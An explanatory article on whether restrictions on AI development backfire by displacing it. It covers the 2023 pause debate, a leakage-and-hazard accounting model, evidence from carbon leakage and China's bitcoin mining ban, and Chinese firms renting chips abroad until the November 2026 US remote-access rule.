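# When restricting AI backfires by shifting development to less visible actors

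## The argument that restricting AI can make it more dangerous

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. In early March 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase, and loaded 80 terabytes of data onto about 300 rented servers containing advanced Nvidia chips. According to Mint's *Chinese AI firms use foreign data centres for chips*, their employer planned to build an AI model there and bring it back to China, which did not require importing any chips.

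The case is an example of displacement, in which restricted activity reappears with another actor, in another place or in a hidden form. A restriction here is any rule or voluntary limit on who may develop, obtain or release AI, or how fast. Critics argue that displacement can leave the world in more danger than before the restriction. The people who take over the work may be less careful, and visibility may fall, meaning that regulators and outside researchers learn less about who is developing what, and how capable and safe it is. Critics must therefore show that danger increased overall, not just that some activity moved. If the work moves to an equally careful developer who reports openly, the restriction has failed without adding much danger. The restriction may still reduce danger overall if only a small part of the work moves, even to less careful or less open developers.

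### What governments and companies restrict, and where the activity goes

Restrictions on inputs limit what a developer needs to start training, above all compute, the processing power used to train or run AI. US export controls on chips are the main example. These controls also apply to chip production. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) lists high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking equipment among the items that one revision covered.

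Restrictions on the speed of research let developers keep their chips but slow the work they do with them. A government can ban training runs above a certain size, or companies can agree to stop for a fixed period. Pacing is a milder version, in which developers deliberately research the most capable models of the time more slowly than they could.

Restrictions on release apply to models that already exist. A company may keep a model to itself, or a government may limit its distribution. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that US policymakers have discussed restricting Chinese models since the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters.

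Finally, a developer can offer a model to some users and refuse others. The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* describes how US companies are trying to stop Chinese rivals from distilling their models, which means training one model on the outputs of a more capable one. Some measures mix these types. The US rule of November 2026 on remote access (renting chips in a data centre in another country without owning or importing them) restricts inputs, but applies only to certain customers.

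Displaced activity can then take several paths:

- It can go abroad, as in the Malaysian case, where the developer rents what it cannot import.
- It can go underground. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* traced a rack of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which no one may ship to China without a US licence, to a data centre in Shanghai.
- It can shift to a rival state. This path requires no smuggling and no travel, since a country that keeps working while another slows down gains ground anyway.
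- It can move to substitute suppliers. Reuters' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips after US curbs* (2026) describes three of China's largest technology companies revising their spending in this way.
- It can retreat into secrecy without breaking any law. The data centre in the Malaysian case asked its Chinese customer to work through a Malaysian company, which both sides thought might attract less scrutiny, as Mint reports.

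These paths overlap, and the Malaysian project took at least two of them at once.

Market concentration is a separate problem, because it can arise even when restrictions don't push development elsewhere. If only the largest developers can afford to comply with a rule, smaller ones drop out, leaving a few companies that regulators can watch easily, so visibility may even improve. Quintin Pope, who took part in the 2023 debate described below, considered the centralisation of power the biggest threat from AI. He opposed rules that would concentrate AI in a few supposedly safer corporations, but was open to rules that help small labs catch up.

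### From the pause letter to the dispute over pacing

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter, "Pause Giant AI Experiments". It asked AI companies to stop training their largest models for six months, and thousands of people signed it. Later that year Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted a written debate on the idea among forecasters, activists and researchers who already considered AI dangerous. *Pause For Thought*, a review of that debate on the blog Astral Codex Ten, notes that the organisers could not find a participant willing to defend the six-month pause the letter proposed.

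There are two main objections that a pause could make AI more dangerous. The first is that it could create a compute overhang. Chips keep improving during a pause, so developers can jump ahead suddenly when it ends, and sudden progress leaves less opportunity to find and correct faults than gradual progress. The second is displacement. The companies that care most about safety are the most likely to obey a pause, so a poorly enforced one lets companies that care less take the lead.

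To keep restrictions from backfiring, some participants favoured waiting until dangerous AI was close and then pausing for slightly less time than the leader's advantage. If the West were two years ahead of China, it could spend almost all of those two years on safety research and still be ahead. But nobody knows how large the lead is or when AI will become dangerous. David Manheim preferred a monitoring agency modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration. He would reserve hostile measures, such as chip export bans, for countries that refuse to cooperate or to regulate AI themselves. Others wanted to stop AI development entirely.

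Nora Belrose argued against any pause in "AI Pause Will Likely Backfire", the essay that gave the displacement argument its best-known form. She assumed that any realistic pause would leave out some countries, and predicted that illegal labs would then form in the pausing countries and train their models remotely on hardware elsewhere. The least safety-conscious researchers would take jobs with employers in countries without a pause, either by moving or by working from home. Governments outside the agreement would invest heavily to get ahead, and their progress would determine when the pausing countries had to resume. Belrose also expected enforcement to weaken every year as hardware became cheaper and smaller.

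Her prediction about remote training resembles what Chinese companies later did in Southeast Asia, but those companies were responding to a foreign export control rather than a pause in their own country, and they generally worked within the rules as authorities then applied them. Their example shows that companies move computing when a border is the only obstacle, but not that researchers would set up illegal labs at home.

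The replies to Belrose drew mostly on history. Gerald Monroe thought such agreements fail, citing the many countries that built nuclear weapons anyway. Manheim answered that there would have been more nuclear states without arms treaties, and he pointed to the successful bans on ozone-destroying chemicals and human cloning. He later conceded that a full moratorium would be harder to reach than he had believed. He also concluded that the two camps differed much more in their predictions than in their values, since participants who expected AI to be safe opposed a pause.

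Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend), was more ambivalent. He thought a unilateral US pause would slow AI significantly, because chips and talent don't move freely to the places with the loosest rules. But he expected faster growth afterwards to recover some of the lost progress, and he didn't know whether that would be 10%, 50% or 90% of it. He also thought a pause would shift development towards places less inclined to regulate it. He therefore considered a year of pause at that time much less valuable than a year of pause later. One critic asked which places with looser rules were ready to take over, since Silicon Valley was already among the least regulated places on Earth. Christiano replied that once the West paused, every country that had not paused would have looser rules by comparison. His reply did not establish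 whether any of those countries could do the work.

The chip controls also led to a commercial version of the argument. By 2024, some executives were saying that the bans would backfire by giving Chinese competitors an edge, according to Deccan Herald's *With smugglers and front companies, China is skirting US AI bans*. This claim concerns American market share and technological leadership. It can be true even if AI becomes no more dangerous, so evidence for it does not necessarily support Belrose's claim.

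In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate on the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. ANI reported that month that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) collects expert assessments of the proposed slowdown. Amodei's plan partly addresses the displacement objection. Evaluators would improve visibility whether or not anyone slows down, and coordination would reduce what a company or country gains by refusing to slow down, although coordination with a rival state remains the hardest part to achieve.

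Nvidia, now among the most prominent voices for the argument, lobbied against the remote-access rule, arguing that it would backfire on the United States, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acts on the opposite view, and BIS (2026) describes rented computing in third countries as a loophole in existing restrictions that the government should close. Nvidia earns money from the sales at issue, which is a reason to look for independent evidence but not to assume that the company is wrong.

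### Why dependence on compute makes control possible

Chips are easier to control than software, which can be copied at almost no cost, or researchers, who can move. Training a frontier model requires many specialised processors working together, and few companies can supply them. Nvidia designs the leading ones and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, according to Hindustan Times' *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear*. The equipment is also bulky. A standard rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra chips is two metres tall and can weigh more than 1,500 kg. A government that monitors chip sales and large data centres can therefore learn about most big training projects without inspecting every laboratory, and it can refuse chips to countries that stay outside an agreement.

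The same dependence allows a rule to spare small users. The remote-access rule measures computing capacity in "total processing performance" and applies above 12 million units. That is the maximum computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A Chinese company that rents a few dozen of these chips falls well below the limit.

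Restricting compute appears to slow companies that train large models. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing. This delay is the company's forecast and has not been measured. The founder of a firm that builds applications on existing models told AFP that such firms are barely affected, because few of them train their own. Restricting compute therefore mainly limits training, and does much less to limit the use of models already in circulation.

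Better algorithms weaken even that control, because they reduce the compute needed for a given result. Suppose the compute required for a fixed capability halves every *h* months, and a government sets its threshold at 1/*k* of today's requirement. Developers can reach the capability below the threshold after *h* × log₂(*k*) months. If the halving time were 12 months and the threshold one eighth of today's requirement, the control would last 36 months. Cutting the threshold in half would add only another 12 months, while bringing many more harmless users under the rule. These figures are illustrative, but the relationship holds for any steady rate of improvement. The most advanced models may stay above the threshold for longer, because leading developers combine better algorithms with more chips.

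Hardware progress also makes restrictions harder to maintain. *Pause For Thought* argues that if training methods and computers keep improving, people will eventually be able to train a cutting-edge model on a laptop, and governments will then have to restrict ordinary computing or accept that such models will exist. The paper also reports testing drastic limits on compute in an online forecasting tool, which delayed the predicted arrival of transformative AI from 2040 to 2070 at most. The output of one tool, with assumptions from 2023, is weak evidence for any particular date, but it illustrates why most participants in the debate regarded control of compute as a way to gain time.

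### US chip controls, October 2022 to November 2026

- **October 7, 2022.** The Biden administration bars sales to China of chips that exceed limits on both computing power and memory bandwidth (how quickly data moves between processor and memory). It also restricts chipmaking technology.
- **October 17, 2023.** BIS tightens the limits to cover any chip with too much computing power, whatever its bandwidth. According to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, it also extends the controls to countries in the Middle East and to overseas companies with headquarters in China.
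- **December 2, 2024.** BIS adds controls on high-bandwidth memory and further chipmaking equipment.
- **January 2025.** BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that also covers certain model weights.
- **April 2025.** The Trump administration restricts sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market.
- **May 2025.** The administration announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
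- **From December 2025.** Washington permits sales of Nvidia's H200 to China under individual licences and takes 25% of the proceeds, as Prothom Alo's *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* reports. The more powerful Blackwell chips remain under the ban. By the end of May 2026 the government has approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies.
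- **November 19, 2026.** The remote-access rule takes effect. It requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides computing above the threshold to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying US-based companies, and it formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

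Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days from that date to obtain a licence. BIS maintains that its 2023 rule always prohibited these rentals, but The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that the rule never expressly mentioned computing delivered as a service. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's claims about past deployments contestable.

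## How much displacement it takes to cancel a restriction's benefit

A restriction backfires when the activity that reappears elsewhere causes more expected harm than the restriction prevented. Whether this happens depends on how much activity reappears and how much more dangerous it is there. Economists have studied the same problem in climate policy, and their methods apply to AI better than their numerical estimates do.

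### The accounting

Suppose a restriction removes an amount *Q* of some activity, such as training large models, and each unit of that activity carries an expected harm *h*. If none of it reappeared, the benefit would be *hQ*. In practice some of it reappears elsewhere, and the share that does so is the leakage rate, *L*. The relative hazard, *r*, is the expected harm of a displaced unit divided by the expected harm of the unit it replaces. Displaced activity therefore adds back harm of *hQ* × *L* × *r*, which gives:

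Net benefit = *hQ*(1 − *L*·*r*) − *V*

*V* is the harm from seeing less of the remaining activity, for instance because developers publish less about their models. Ignoring *V*, the restriction backfires only if *L*·*r* is greater than 1.

In a hypothetical example, a restriction removes activity with an expected harm of 100, and a quarter of that activity moves abroad, so *L* = 0.25. If the developers who take it over are three times as dangerous (*r* = 3), they add back 75, and the restriction keeps 25% of its gross benefit. If they are five times as dangerous, they add back 125, and expected harm is higher than with no restriction. The break-even point is *r* = 4, or 1/*L*.

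| Leakage rate (*L*) | Relative hazard at which the benefit disappears | Share of gross benefit left if *r* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 85% |
| 10% | 10 | 70% |
| 25% | 4 | 25% |
| 50% | 2 | −50% |
| 100% | 1 | −200% |

The engineers who took their hard drives to Malaysia therefore showed only that *L* is above zero for US chip controls, not that *L*·*r* is above 1. But a restriction with a low leakage rate can still do more harm than good, as it would if 5% of the activity moved to someone more than 20 times as dangerous.

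Averages can hide a small share of displaced activity that causes most of the harm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20% of the restricted activity moves to companies as careful as the original ones, and another 4% moves to a covert project that is 15 times as dangerous. The harm added back is 0.20 × 1 + 0.04 × 15, or 80% of the gross benefit. The covert project accounts for a sixth of the displaced activity but three quarters of the displaced harm. Measuring only how much activity moved, and not who took it over, would miss most of that harm.

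When a restriction reduces visibility, it takes less displacement to make it backfire. If *V* equals a fifth of the gross benefit, the restriction backfires once *L*·*r* exceeds 0.8. If a restriction brings new reporting duties or outside evaluators, *V* can be negative, which adds to the benefit.

Measuring *L* requires estimating what would have happened without the restriction, since a company that opens a data centre abroad may have planned to do so anyway. The share of China's AI compute located overseas, for example, is not a leakage rate, because it divides overseas compute by all Chinese compute rather than by the activity that the restriction removed.

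### Why relative hazard is disputed

To estimate *L*, researchers can at least count chips, data centres or companies. Relative hazard is a ratio of expected harms, and nobody can calculate it from past disasters because the worst harms people fear from AI have not happened. Observers rely instead on indirect signs, such as whether a developer publishes safety tests or protects its models from theft. Some of these signs measure openness as much as safety, and how much a developer publishes may not reflect how careful it is.

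The answer also depends on which harm one is worried about. Someone who mainly fears that developers will lose control of their systems might put *r* near 1 for a Chinese company, reasoning that the technical problem is the same everywhere. Someone who mainly fears a rival's military use of AI will put *r* much higher. The value of *r* could even be below 1 if the developers who take over have fewer chips and train weaker models. If two people agree that *L* is 0.25, but one puts *r* at 2 and the other at 6, they will disagree about whether the restriction backfired.

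Belrose's case against a pause relies on a high *r*. She expected the researchers who left to be the least safety-conscious ones, so displaced work would be more dangerous than average even if the destination country were no more reckless than the one they left. That is plausible, but people and companies also move because they have the money and contacts to do so, and those are weak evidence of how careful they are.

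The same harm could also be counted twice. If a covert project is more dangerous because no outsider can check it, that danger belongs in *r*. *V* should cover only the wider harms of ignorance, such as a government misjudging how advanced the frontier is.

### What research on carbon leakage found

The idea of leakage comes from climate policy. If Europe puts a price on carbon and other regions do not, some steel and cement production may move to those regions and raise emissions there, offsetting part of Europe's cuts. *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2013) defines the leakage ratio as the rise in emissions outside the countries with a climate policy divided by the fall in emissions inside them. The ratio is measured in emissions rather than tonnes of steel, so it already includes any difference in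 how dirty production is and corresponds to *L*·*r*. A ratio above 100% means the policy has backfired.

Branger and Quirion collected 310 estimates of carbon leakage, the share of a climate policy's emissions cuts offset by increases elsewhere, from 25 modelling studies. Without charges on the carbon content of imports, typical estimates ran from 5% to 25%, with a mean of 14%, and the highest was 41%. At the mean, a policy kept 86% of its gross benefit. Leakage could in theory exceed 100% if foreign producers emit more per unit of output, but all the estimates were far below that.

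Leakage was lower when more countries took part. In the statistical analysis, widening the group from Europe, with 15% of world emissions, to China and the industrialised countries except Russia, with 71%, lowered leakage by about 7 percentage points. Charging imports for their carbon content lowered it by about 6 points. A more recent review, *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, also found lower rates where schemes covered more of the world's emissions or included measures against leakage.

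Almost all of these numbers come from models. Branger and Quirion reported that studies of climate policies already in force had so far found no evidence of leakage, and their own analysis explained only about half of the variation between estimates. Misch and Wingender (2021), in *Revisiting Carbon Leakage*, still described the rate as significantly uncertain. The rate also varies by industry. *Carbon Leakage under Incomplete Environmental Regulation* gives an illustrative estimate of 25–30% or much higher for steel under the EU's emissions trading system, unless the regulated producers become substantially more efficient.

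At least one model did produce a backfire. Babiker (2005), in *Climate change policy, market structure, and carbon leakage*, obtained leakage of up to 130%. At 130%, climate policy in industrialised countries raises global emissions. According to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC, 2007), the UN body that assesses climate research, the model's estimates ranged from 25% to 130% depending on the assumptions. The high figures came mainly from assuming that production becomes cheaper as a firm grows, that energy-intensive firms behave strategically, and that buyers regard all firms' products as identical. Under those assumptions, when a firm loses customers to a foreign rival, its costs rise and the rival's fall, so it loses still more customers. The IPCC added that other studies pointed to real-world conditions that make such outcomes unlikely.

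AI development has some of the features that Babiker assumed. A few large companies dominate it, and a model costs a lot to train but little to copy, so the cost per user falls as a developer grows. Babiker's assumption that customers treat competing products as identical less clearly applies to AI models. These similarities are a reason not to assume that leakage in AI will stay near 14%, but they aren't evidence that it will be anywhere near 100%.

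Researchers have also measured whether environmental rules drive factories to "pollution havens", countries with weaker rules. Hanna (2010), in *US Environmental Regulation and FDI*, studied US-based multinationals between 1966 and 1999. Under the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970, polluting plants faced much stricter rules in counties whose air failed federal standards than in counties that met them. Hanna could therefore compare firms in the same industry, and the same firm in different years, to separate the effect of regulation from that of oil shocks and recessions. Regulation caused the affected firms to increase their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%.

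This movement was small compared with what stayed. Hanna (2006), in the working-paper version, estimated the total increase at about 0.6% of the multinationals' domestic assets in polluting industries. This figure compares the increase with all such assets, not with the production that regulation removed, so it is not a leakage rate. It also understates the movement a uniform national rule would have caused, because some firms could avoid the rules by moving to another US county.

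Displaced activity does not automatically move to the place with the loosest rules, which matters for relative hazard. Hanna also found that heavily regulated firms did not disproportionately increase their investment in developing countries, which typically had weaker environmental laws, and that larger multinationals accounted for much of the increase.

How much displacement it takes also depends on where the harm falls. Smog and soot do much of their damage near the factory, so moving a plant abroad can still clean the air at home. Carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever a factory emits it. Many of the feared harms from AI are like carbon dioxide's, because a model trained in one country can cause harm in another.

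### China's ban on bitcoin mining

In 2021 China banned a form of computing, Bitcoin mining. It had hosted most of the world's miners, who run specialised machines that compete to guess a number. Whoever guesses correctly adds the next block of transactions to Bitcoin's shared record and receives new coins and fees. The network's total rate of guessing, its hashrate, shows how much computing power miners are using. Inner Mongolia acted in March 2021, citing environmental concerns, and other provinces followed in May and June (de Vries, Gallersdörfer and colleagues, 2022, *Revisiting Bitcoin's carbon footprint*).

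The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance tracked where the miners went using location data from four mining pools, in which miners combine their machines and share the rewards. China's share of bitcoin mining had already fallen from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021, before the national ban (Rauchs 2021, *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus*). By July it was officially zero. The US and Kazakhstan both more than doubled their shares between April and August (Rauchs 2021, *Geographic shift*). The Centre's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) then documented China's return to mining.

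| Reported share of world bitcoin mining | Sept 2019 | April 2021 | Aug 2021 | Jan 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 75.5% | 46% | 0% | 21.1% |
| United States | 4.1% | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| Kazakhstan | 1.4% | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% |

The world's hashrate fell by 38% in June 2021, roughly China's share before the ban, which suggests that Chinese miners switched off their machines. By late December it had almost fully recovered, and in February 2022 it reached a record. Taken at face value, these figures imply that *L* was close to 1 after six months. The true rate was probably lower, because mining was already growing elsewhere. US hashrate rose by about two thirds between January and June 2021, and some of the machines that replaced China's lost capacity would have started up without a ban.

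Part of the recovery happened inside China. Reported Chinese mining jumped from zero in August to 22% of the world total in September. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance doubted that miners could have found or built so many hidden sites in a month. It thought it more likely that many had kept mining covertly behind foreign proxy servers, which disguise a user's location, and later felt safe enough to use Chinese ones. Underground miners also used off-grid electricity and ran their machines at small, scattered sites.

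The ban never ended this covert mining. China was back in third place with 14% of the world total at the end of October 2025, according to the South China Morning Post's *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* (2025). Public data no longer show where in China the machines are, although TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) reports that industry sources repeatedly mention Xinjiang. This gap is an example of *V*, because researchers could follow miners from province to province before the ban.

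The mining that left China also became dirtier. De Vries and colleagues estimated that the average carbon intensity of the network's electricity rose 17%, from 478 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour in 2020 to 558 grams in August 2021. Its renewable share fell from 41.6% to 25.1%. Miners had lost access to hydropower in Sichuan and Yunnan, and many moved to Kazakhstan, which burns hard coal in inefficient plants. De Vries told Fortune (2022) that Kazakhstan's coal was 50% more carbon-intensive than China's.

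Neumueller (2022), in *A deep dive into Bitcoin's environmental impact*, estimated a smaller change, from 491 grams in 2020 to 532 in 2021, a rise of 8%, and also concluded that the ban had made Bitcoin's environmental footprint worse. His 2021 average includes the months before the ban, which partly explains the gap between the two estimates. Both estimates depend on location data from the pools, which covered less than half of the network. Those data placed several per cent of mining in Germany and Ireland, where researchers know of no large operations. When de Vries and colleagues reassigned that share to other countries, their August figure rose to 574 grams.

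These averages cover the whole network, whereas *r* concerns only the mining that moved. A rough estimate of *r* assumes that 45% of world mining left China, that it had been as carbon-intensive there as the network average, and that nothing else changed. A 17% rise in the average then means that the relocated mining became about 38% more carbon-intensive (0.17 ÷ 0.45), so *r* was about 1.4. With that *r*, the ban increased emissions if more than roughly 70% of the mining reappeared. The speed of the recovery makes this plausible, but nobody knows how much mining would have grown without the ban.

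Even for a harm as measurable as carbon, *r* was not constant. During the 2020 rainy season, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9% to 61.1%, while that of Xinjiang, which relies mainly on coal, fell from 55.1% to 9.6%. A miner who left China was therefore probably giving up hydropower in the rainy season and coal in the dry season.

Whether the ban worked also depends on its purpose. The Chinese government's Financial Stability and Development Committee announced it. If the committee mainly wanted to reduce financial risk inside China, mining that moved to Texas or Kazakhstan had an *r* close to zero for that purpose, and the ban could succeed even if every mining machine restarted abroad.

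### Where the comparison with AI training holds and where it fails

AI developers, like bitcoin miners, need many specialised machines and plenty of electricity. They can use machines far from where they live and hide behind intermediaries. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold model AI regulation as a game in which companies comply with a new rule, evade it or leave the market, while regulators decide whether to pursue evaders. Companies are more likely to comply when evasion costs more than compliance, or when they expect tougher rules later. The leakage rate therefore depends partly on enforcement.

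Host countries can change their policies too. After power shortages, Kazakhstan raised taxes on Bitcoin miners and began to crack down on unregistered ones, and its share of world mining fell. An AI developer that moves abroad may likewise find its new host becoming less welcoming.

But Bitcoin's design encourages leakage in a way that AI training does not. The software adjusts the difficulty of the guessing so that someone succeeds about every ten minutes, however many machines take part. When Chinese miners switched off, the remaining miners split the same flow of new coins among fewer machines, which gave them a reason to add machines. An AI company that stops training may lose customers to its rivals, but those rivals need skilled researchers as well as chips to replace its work.

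Mining is also easier to divide and hide than frontier training. Each mining machine makes its guesses independently, so hundreds of small sites can do the work of one large one. Scattered sites are much less useful for frontier training because its processors have to work together. China also banned the use of machines that miners already owned and could ship abroad, while US export controls restrict the supply of chips, so a Chinese AI company that moves its training overseas still has to find advanced chips there. These differences suggest that *L* should be lower for frontier training than it was for bitcoin mining.

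Relative hazard could be much higher for AI, though. Emissions from mining rise roughly in line with electricity use, so displacing a little mining does little damage, but the harm from AI may depend on a few of the most capable models. If one of 20 equally large training projects moves to a reckless developer, *L* is 5%, yet that project could cause more harm than the other 19 would have together.

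Researchers studying AI also lack an equivalent of the hashrate, which showed within weeks how much mining had stopped and how much had resumed. They have to estimate *L* from chip shipments, rental contracts and companies' own statements, and they have no physical measure like grams of carbon for calculating *r*.

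## Training that moves to other countries

US export controls kept Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips but, until November 2026, appeared to let them rent the same chips abroad. Many did, and renting chips abroad is now the best-documented way AI training has moved in response to a restriction. These companies went abroad to get hardware, and there is much less evidence that developers go abroad to escape safety rules.

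### How a company rents chips it cannot buy

In a typical arrangement, a data-centre operator in a country such as Malaysia buys servers containing Nvidia chips and leases some or all of them to a Chinese company. The chips never enter China, and no Chinese company owns them. The Chinese company's engineers send their training data over the internet or carry it on hard drives, run the training job remotely, and bring the finished model home as a file.

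The export rules depend on the buyer's parent company as well as on the destination. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, even if the company is outside China. That requirement dates from November 2023. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, therefore couldn't avoid the controls by buying chips through a Malaysian subsidiary, and had to rent them from a company with no Chinese parent.

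Renting computing capacity from such a provider looked legal because BIS controls exports of goods, software and technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier advice from the agency that a company providing computing capacity ships none of these to its customer, so the service fell outside the export rules. In May 2025 BIS warned about data centres that train models for Chinese companies. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, chip suppliers were to treat such training as a red flag for possible military-intelligence use or work on weapons of mass destruction. The warning didn't ban ordinary commercial training.

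In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to close the gap, the Remote Access Security Act, by a large majority (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it has not become law. WilmerHale points out that BIS had lobbied for the bill, apparently because the agency believed it needed new powers to regulate rentals. BIS now claims to have those powers already, which leaves its November rule open to legal challenge.

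### How much training moved

The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest language models in Southeast Asian data centres, including in Singapore and Malaysia. The practice had grown since Washington restricted the H20 chip that April. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia through a company called Aolani Cloud. By the measure in the November rule, that cluster would have the computing power of roughly 82,000 H100 chips, or 108 times the amount that now requires a licence.

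Data-centre construction fits these reports. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded when the AI Diffusion Rule came out in January 2025, the analyst Dylan Patel said that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of capacity over a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He believed that ByteDance and other Chinese companies accounted for much of it. Patel also named ByteDance as a top customer of Oracle and Google, so American companies were supplying some of its computing capacity.

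Estimates of the total vary widely:

| Source | Period | Estimated contribution of remote access |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, earlier model | April 2026 | More than a third of China's compute |
| King | May 2026 | Could add over 60% to China's compute |
| ChinaTalk, newer model | November 2026 | About a fifth |
| Institute for Progress, via ServerNews | 2026 | 1.0 of 4.6 million H100-equivalents (22%) |
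| Institute for Progress, via ServerNews | 2027 | 2.8 of 8.8 million H100-equivalents (32%) |

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, counted Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud services, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. News reports often round its 2026 figure up to a quarter, and Business Standard describes the figure as a projection for the end of that year. The 2027 figure also assumed that China would continue renting foreign cloud services, since the institute was urging Washington to restrict this.

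King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, looked only at American cloud capacity and asked how much difference a modest Chinese share of it would make. If renting added 60% to China's compute, rented chips would make up about three eighths of the new total. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* cut its estimate of that share from over a third to about a fifth when it adopted a new model of China's computing supply, which shows how much the answer depends on assumptions. An earlier ChinaTalk article, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, claimed accuracy only to within an order of magnitude and named remote access and smuggling as the two biggest sources of error.

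Rented chips probably matter more for frontier training than their share of the total suggests. They tend to be in much larger clusters than Chinese-made chips, and ChinaTalk estimates that they provide a third of the compute China can use for its most advanced models. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, analyzed Chinese models and concluded that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had all built recent ones on Blackwell chips. If he is right, the companies must have rented the chips or obtained smuggled ones, but his analysis doesn't show which.

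The leakage rate depends on how many chips China would have bought without the controls, which nobody knows. If the controls kept Chinese companies from owning the equivalent of 5 million more H100s, the 1 million they rented abroad would put leakage at 20%. If the figure were 2 million, leakage would be 50%. Both rates would be lower if some companies would have rented abroad even without the controls.

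Relative hazard (*r*) is probably close to 1 here, because the same engineers train the same models for the same company, just in a building in another country. With *r* near 1 and leakage below 100%, renting abroad can undo much of what the chip controls achieve, but it can't by itself make them backfire.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

BIS released the rule on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later. It is an interim final rule, so it applies during the public comment period, which runs to January 19, 2027, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). BIS said the rule was written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that government departments disagreed about issuing it.

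Under the central provision, a chip supplier needs a licence only if it knows that a foreign data centre exceeds the 12-million-unit limit for Chinese customers. The National Law Review calculates that 334 B200 chips or five of Nvidia's 72-chip racks exceed this limit. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer receive more than twice that amount per year without a licence.

Several provisions anticipate ways around the limit:

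- A data centre cannot avoid the rule by splitting capacity between sites. Facilities that share workloads "as a unified whole" count as one, even if only a digital network connects them.
- Suppliers must find out who owns or controls the data centre's customers. If the operator won't or can't answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use until the supplier resolves the doubt.
- An intermediary doesn't help either. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule also covers customers who train models for Chinese companies or provide models to them.
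- Chips already in place can come under the rule. An operator that starts renting existing machines to Chinese companies above the limit needs authorisation for the change of use.

The separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies whoever the final user is, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there to be higher than normal. The exception for American-owned buyers applies only if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the published rule also requires licences for the United Arab Emirates, except for transactions involving only pre-approved companies.

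Operators that already provide large amounts of compute to Chinese companies must obtain permission by February 17, 2027, to continue. BIS will consider each application individually, so this is not a ban, but it has not said what would lead it to approve or refuse one. ChinaTalk reports that the agency expects about a hundred extra applications a year.

If the supplier reports the arrangement, the rule exempts data centres that provide computing only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content. ByteDance could therefore still rent chips to choose videos for TikTok users, but not to train a chatbot. BIS would have to verify what the customer runs, because the same chips can do both.

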